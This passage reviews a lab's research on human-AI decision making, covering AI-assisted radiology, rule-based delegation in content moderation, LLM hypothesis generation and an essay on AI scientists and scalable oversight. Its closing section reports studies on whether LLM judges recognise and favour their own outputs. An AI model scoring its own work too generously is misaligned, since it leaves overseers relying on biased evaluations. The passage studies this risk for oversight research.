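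This standard applied to the tasks in 39 of the 46 studies from the lab's survey, and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions in all 39. Only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and 7 did so in every condition. In 25, the researchers judged answers by a different rule from the one that set participants' pay. A later version of the paper has the blunter title *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*.

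The criticism does not affect comparisons between groups, such as the hotel experiment's finding that people did better with the label and shaded words than with the label alone. It is less clear that workers who saw only the label relied on it too little, because they did not know how accurate the model was. Workers who knew it was 87% accurate faced a much better-defined problem but still scored well below 87%, so missing information can't explain the whole shortfall.

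*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 370 results from 106 experiments, suggests that the shortfall is common. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the person was the stronger partner and reduce it when the AI was. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. The lab mostly studied tasks on which the AI was well ahead, so one would expect human-AI teams to fall short there.

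### Radiologists and prostate scans

Chen and colleagues responded to one of the survey's criticisms by testing experts. Eight practicing radiologists from the United States and Europe looked for clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI scans, a task on which experienced readers often disagree. Biopsies had established the right answer for every test case. The AI gave a yes-or-no prediction and, when it predicted cancer, outlined the suspicious area.

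In the first session, each radiologist diagnosed 75 cases alone, then saw the AI's prediction and made a final decision. At least 30 days later, they returned for 100 cases, 50 of which they had seen before. This time they began with a summary of their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy and their accuracy with its help, and had to answer a question to show they had read it. They also saw the AI's prediction from the start of each case.

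| Cases | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First session, all 75 | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Second session, all 100 | not measured | 69.6% | 76.0% |
| 50 shared cases, first session | 62.5% | 65.7% | 70.0% |
| 50 shared cases, second session | not measured | 64.7% | 70.0% |

Radiologists did better with the AI's help, but still worse than the AI itself. The remaining gap was statistically significant in the second session and on the shared cases, though not on the full set of 75. In the first session, a radiologist disagreed with the AI on about 23 cases and switched to its answer in only about 5 of them. Although radiologists were right 44.4% of the time when they overruled the AI, they would have done better to switch more often.

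Feedback made no significant difference to accuracy on the shared cases. This counts against the idea that people under-rely on AI only because nobody has told them how good it is. The evidence is limited because the researchers introduced the feedback and the earlier predictions together, and because the AI did better in the second session than the feedback had suggested.

The results fit Fok and Weld's argument, since an outline shows a radiologist where to look, but confirming cancer takes a biopsy. No group worked without the outlines, so the study can't show what the outlines contributed. The lab's theory is harder to test here. Under that theory, people need relevant knowledge to outperform an AI, but having it doesn't guarantee that they will. Radiologists have plenty of relevant knowledge, so either success or failure would have fit the theory.

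Hullman, whose criticism had drawn on the lab's survey, became a coauthor of the paper. The February 2025 version doesn't list Hullman or Ziyang Guo, but Chen's page names both on the version published at the FAccT conference that year. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way of measuring reliance that Guo and Hullman had worked on. The method compares people with an ideal decision maker who makes the best use of both the human's and the AI's judgments. This separates following the AI too often or too rarely overall from following it in the wrong cases.

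Chen's doctoral thesis, *Human-AI Decision Making with Case Studies in Radiology* (2025), applied this method to the prostate data. Radiologists followed the AI more in the second session, and their overall rate of reliance came closer to the ideal, but they did not become significantly more accurate. They still had trouble knowing which predictions to trust. Chen also varied the relative weight given to missed cancers and false alarms, since doctors may reasonably care more about one than the other. The AI alone performed best under every weighting.

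Chen identified a possible way to beat both the radiologist and the AI, which was to diagnose cancer only when the two agree. This would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss every cancer that either of them missed. In the first session, it could have caught at most 78.3% of cancers on average, compared with 82.6% for the AI alone. Chen and colleagues had earlier tried a majority vote of all eight AI-assisted radiologists, though few hospitals could spare that many for one scan. The vote was right on 55 of the 75 cases in the first session, compared with 52 for the AI. In the second session, it was right on 75% of cases, compared with 76% for the AI.

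Two sessions may also be too short to show how doctors would treat an AI they use every day. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as they began using AI to find blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. Some radiologists still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all. Patient mortality did not change. The falling rejection rate could mean either that radiologists got better at judging when to trust the AI or that they checked its findings less carefully.

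## From explaining AI advice to overseeing AI work

In the experiments on hotel reviews and prostate scans, a person made the final decision on every case. That is slow, and it rests on the assumption that a person should decide. While still at Boulder, Tan had asked which tasks people want to hand to AI.

### What people would hand over

In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) proposed four factors that might explain how much of a task people would delegate to AI: a person's motivation to do the task, its difficulty, its risk, and trust in the AI. They listed 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to reading a child a bedtime story. Each online participant rated one task and chose a level of delegation from 1 (the person works alone) to 4 (the AI works alone). Half imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking someone qualified to do it.

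The most common answer was 2, which meant the person leads and the AI assists. No task averaged 3.5 or more, the researchers' threshold for preferring full automation. Among tasks an expert would do, diagnosing cancer averaged 2.0 and explaining the options to a cancer patient averaged 1.4. Scheduling a business meeting, a task people imagined doing themselves, averaged 3.0. These averages are rough because each comes from about five people, and participants often disagreed.

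People were more willing to delegate a task when they were confident that the AI could do it (a correlation of 0.52 for their own tasks and 0.59 for an expert's) and when they thought the AI shared their values. Willingness to delegate had no significant relationship with how much people felt they needed an explanation, an awkward result for a group that studied explanations. It also did not depend significantly on whether people thought someone should be accountable for mistakes, though accountability became central to Tan's argument about science six years later. Participants were judging the AI of 2019, and Lubars and Tan expected preferences to change.

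### Rules for when a model may act alone

Online communities receive too many comments for a person to consider each one with an AI's advice. Lai and colleagues proposed "conditional delegation", in which people decide in advance where they trust a model to act alone. In their content-moderation study, participants searched for a keyword, looked at how the model had labelled comments containing it, and added the keyword as a rule if the labels seemed right. The system would then report a comment only if it contained a chosen keyword and the model labelled it toxic. By contrast, Reddit's AutoModerator tool can report every comment that contains a keyword, without using a model.

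The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that really are toxic. For a set of keywords $R$,

$$\text{precision}(R)=\frac{|\{x:\ x\text{ is toxic, contains a word in }R,\text{ and the model flags it}\}|}{|\{x:\ x\text{ contains a word in }R\text{ and the model flags it}\}|}$$

On Wikipedia comments, "you" was among the most productive rules, which shows how a person and a model can complement each other. Reporting every comment that contains the word would be absurd, but the model was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of it.

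The researchers recruited 240 online workers and asked each to write at least ten rules. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, and half with Reddit comments, which didn't. Some participants wrote AutoModerator-style rules without AI. The others saw the model's labels alone, the labels with the words behind each prediction highlighted, or the labels with both the highlights and a list of the words the model relied on most.

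On both sites, the model was more precise within the participants' rules than when it acted on every comment. On Wikipedia it also beat the rules written without AI, which Lai and colleagues counted as complementary performance, but on Reddit it did not. The model was so weak on Reddit that about two in five of its reports would have been wrong even if it had reported only its highest-confidence predictions. When the researchers tried a version of the model in a real Reddit community, the moderators asked them to shut it down because of false alarms.

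Explanations again failed to improve the decisions. The list of influential words helped people write rules faster, but on Reddit, participants who saw it wrote less precise sets of rules than participants without AI. They may have copied words from the list without checking how the model handled them.

Rules can only remove the model's reports, so they let through some toxic comments that the model would have caught. The complementary performance on Wikipedia doesn't reflect that loss because it was measured by precision. The participants were also not moderators, and most wrote only slightly more than the required ten rules. Still, unlike the earlier experiments, the study had people judge once, for a whole class of comments, whether the model was reliable.

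### Turning examples into hypotheses

Readers who saw the word "Chicago" highlighted had to work out for themselves why it might indicate a fake review. In 2024, the lab began using language models to describe such patterns in sentences. *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called HypoGeniC. One of its hypotheses was that reviews mentioning personal experiences or special occasions, such as birthdays or weddings, are more likely to be genuine.

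HypoGeniC works as follows:

1. A language model reads a few labelled examples and proposes hypotheses.
2. For each new example, the model predicts the label several times, using one of the highest-scoring hypotheses each time.
3. HypoGeniC updates the scores of those hypotheses according to whether the predictions were right.
4. Examples that too many hypotheses get wrong go into a pool. When the pool is full, the model writes new hypotheses to account for them, and HypoGeniC keeps the highest scorers from the old and new ones.

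The score of hypothesis $i$ is

$$r_i=\frac{\text{correct predictions}}{n_i}+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_i}}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of examples used to test it, $t$ is the number seen so far, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to favour hypotheses with little testing. Suppose that $t=50$ and $\alpha=0.5$. A hypothesis that was right on 35 of 50 examples scores $0.70+0.14=0.84$. One that was right on only 3 of 5 scores $0.60+0.44=1.04$, so HypoGeniC tries it first. With more testing, its bonus shrinks and its accuracy decides whether it survives.

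The researchers used the same collection of hotel reviews as the lab's first experiment on deception:

| Model | Three examples in the prompt | HypoGeniC's hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-2.1 | 51.0% | 75.3% |
| Mixtral | 56.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 55.0% | 60.7% |

These are HypoGeniC's best results across all the settings tried, so they probably overstate its accuracy. Conventional models trained on 200 reviews were more accurate, at 84.0% and 88.7%, but they don't give a reader any hypotheses. On two other tasks, predicting which headline got more clicks and which tweet got more retweets, the same conventional models were right only about half the time, while the hypotheses led to 60–64% accuracy. Even with 1,000 training examples, the best conventional results were 60% and 62%.

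In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) added summaries of published research to the method and tested whether the resulting hypotheses helped people judge texts. They recruited 60 online participants, gave some of them three hypotheses, and had each judge 14 texts. Accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews was 57.1% without hypotheses and 64.6% with them. Accuracy at telling AI-written stories from human ones was 58.9% without hypotheses and 73.1% with them. Both differences were statistically significant.

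The hotel result is encouraging because participants saw no AI label and had to apply the hypotheses themselves. It fits the lab's earlier idea that an explanation can help by teaching people something about the task. But no group saw highlighted words, so the study can't show that sentences work better than highlights. With their best hypotheses, the language models were about 71–78% accurate on hotel reviews, which was still better than the participants. The researchers call the study a proof of concept. They chose the three hypotheses partly by testing which ones the model's accuracy depended on and partly by their own judgment. They see making such choices as the essence of how people and AI will do science together.

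Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HypoBench*, tested how much of the truth such methods find. Nobody knows the full truth about what makes a review look fake, so the researchers also built artificial datasets from rules they knew. In one, a college admits students who have an A in math and at least one publication, and accepts lower grades from first-generation students. The discovery rate multiplies two numbers:

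$$\text{HDR}=\frac{\text{true features found}}{\text{all true features}}\times\text{average correctness of the relationships described}$$

A method that finds three of four features and describes their effects with an average correctness of 0.8 scores 0.6. The researchers used GPT-4o, another language model, to do the grading. The best result was 93.8% on the basic datasets but 38.8% on harder ones. The researchers made datasets harder by adding noise, irrelevant details or more features, by making features interact, or by hinting at a feature instead of stating it. On real data, the methods had trouble producing hypotheses that were both plausible and new.

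This discovery rate doesn't penalise false hypotheses, although a scientist would have to spend time ruling them out. Other papers criticise the approach more broadly. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) objects to judging hypotheses by weak measures of prediction and adds formal statistical tests. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) argues that language models often produce inconsistent sets of rules, and uses logic programming to find a consistent one. According to *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), most data-based benchmarks lack a fully specified mechanism for a hypothesis to explain.

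### Tan's case against autonomous AI scientists

In his October 2025 essay *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, Tan considers who should choose among AI-generated ideas and opposes the goal of building systems that form hypotheses, run experiments and write papers on their own. He argues that science is mainly a problem of allocating scarce resources. Scientists have limited time, attention and money, and more ideas don't make a biology experiment or a season of climate fieldwork any cheaper. AI could write millions of papers, and scientists might never notice the ones with real breakthroughs.

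Deciding what deserves those resources depends on what people value. Tan therefore gives scientists two jobs as AI takes over more of the production. As *selectors*, they decide which ideas to pursue and when to abandon them. As *evaluators*, they check whether a hypothesis is new and important, whether an experiment is sound and whether the code contains errors. He accepts that AI may become good at some of these choices, but objects that it can't take responsibility for them, whereas scientists must take responsibility for the results they publish.

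Tan also thinks scientists come to understand their subject by selecting and evaluating. He compares automating that work to using a forklift at the gym. The forklift can usefully bring more weights, but a person who lets it do the lifting won't get stronger.

The essay introduced Hypogenic.ai, a website built by the lab, with credit to Haokun Liu. Its IdeaHub lets scientists rate and discuss research ideas from people and AI, and a separate assistant helps generate them. Tan suggests that a record of who spotted a promising idea early could eventually earn people credit for good judgment. At launch, these features mostly helped scientists choose ideas and did little to help with the harder job of checking finished work.

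Agent4Science, a later project, is a social network for AI agents. According to the UChicago Data Science Institute, the agents share papers, write peer reviews and debate one another, while people configure and observe them. The institute says human oversight remains central. But the project is slightly at odds with Tan's essay, because the agents do some of the evaluating that he assigned to scientists, and setting an agent's personality and expertise is not the same as checking its reviews.

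### Ability and accountability

In his essay, Tan predicts that AI will not replace human scientists, and he argues that people are responsible for scientific choices whether or not AI makes them well. Whether the prediction comes true depends on how capable AI becomes, and the essay includes no experiment to test it.

Tan's example of good practice is the Virtual Lab, a project in which scientists set the goal, worked with AI agents and thoroughly validated the results before publishing them in *Nature*. The project shows that this division of labour can succeed, but not that it is necessary. The HypoBench results from Tan's lab are evidence that AI methods missed many patterns in early 2025. But finding patterns is different from choosing which ones to pursue, and these results are weak evidence about later models.

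Mathematics exposes a gap in Tan's account of evaluation. A computer can check a fully formal proof, however long, so human attention need not limit how many proofs can be verified. People would still have to decide whether a theorem matters and what it means. Tan's worry about scarce resources applies much more strongly in fields where only an expensive experiment can settle a question.

Better AI could prove the prediction wrong, but it couldn't refute the claim about responsibility in the same way, because that claim is about who should answer for a decision. The forklift argument would still hold too, since scientists can miss out on understanding however good the AI is. But keeping people responsible has a drawback that the essay doesn't take into account. In the lab's prostate study, radiologists made the final decisions and were less accurate than the AI they overruled. If the same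 happens in science, keeping a person in charge may sometimes mean choosing worse experiments. Holding someone accountable also does little good if they can't tell whether the work they sign off on is sound.

### AI systems as judges of AI work

Tan calls the evaluation of AI-produced science an instance of scalable oversight. This is probably his clearest public link between the lab's work and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. His other statements are less clear. The abstract of a February 2024 talk, on the University of Chicago's *Human-centered AI* (2024) page, compares a human to a puzzle piece whose shape designers must know before they can build an AI to fit it. Tan planned to end by comparing his perspective with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, but the abstract doesn't give his conclusion.

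Tan's spring 2026 course on language models cited a 2022 paper by Bowman and colleagues on measuring scalable oversight. It also cited three papers on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Teaching these papers doesn't imply that Tan thinks the methods work.

Shi Feng connects the two subjects more directly. His biography in a 2024 George Mason University talk notice describes his work on scalable oversight as an extension of his earlier interests in human-AI collaboration, evaluating interpretability, and how well AI withstands inputs designed to fool it. Feng had studied AI explanations before he joined Tan's group, so only part of that history can be credited to the lab.

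The talk was about AI output that looks correct but is subtly flawed. Many proposals for catching such flaws use AI to assist the human evaluators, so AI systems end up judging AI output. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied one resulting risk in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They found that models such as GPT-4 could distinguish their own summaries from those of other models and people with better-than-chance accuracy. When the researchers trained models to do this better, those models also favoured their own summaries more strongly.

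Tan's lab initially used this finding in *Literature Meets Data*, citing it as a possible reason why accuracy at spotting AI-written stories fell by 24 points when a different model applied the hypotheses. A year later, in *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) disputed that models can recognise their own text. They had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each write 100 short texts and 100 longer ones, then asked every model about every text.

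When the question was "did you write this?", a model could score 90% by always answering no. The models averaged 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500. When they had to pick the author from a list of all ten models, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. Only four or five models ever named themselves. On the longer texts, they picked a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time, though those models had written 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, models often associated good writing with those two families.

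Bai and colleagues also argue that the improvements over chance in earlier studies were very small. But their results don't straightforwardly overturn the 2024 finding, because naming one author out of ten is a different task from distinguishing one's own news summary from someone else's. The studies also used different models and kinds of writing.

Results also differ across other tests. Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, had one model alter part of a story written by another, then asked the original model to find the change. Six models did this better than chance, though success varied widely between pairs. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes a method that plants a hidden signal while a model writes and later looks for it in the internal activity of a model reading the text. The method identified the source more than 98% of the time,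 which makes it promising for tracing AI text but doesn't show that a model could name the author if asked.

For oversight, it matters more whether an AI judge scores its own work too generously, which *Know Thyself?* didn't test. A model might prefer its own style even if it can't identify who wrote the text, so failing to recognise its own work wouldn't make it a fair judge.
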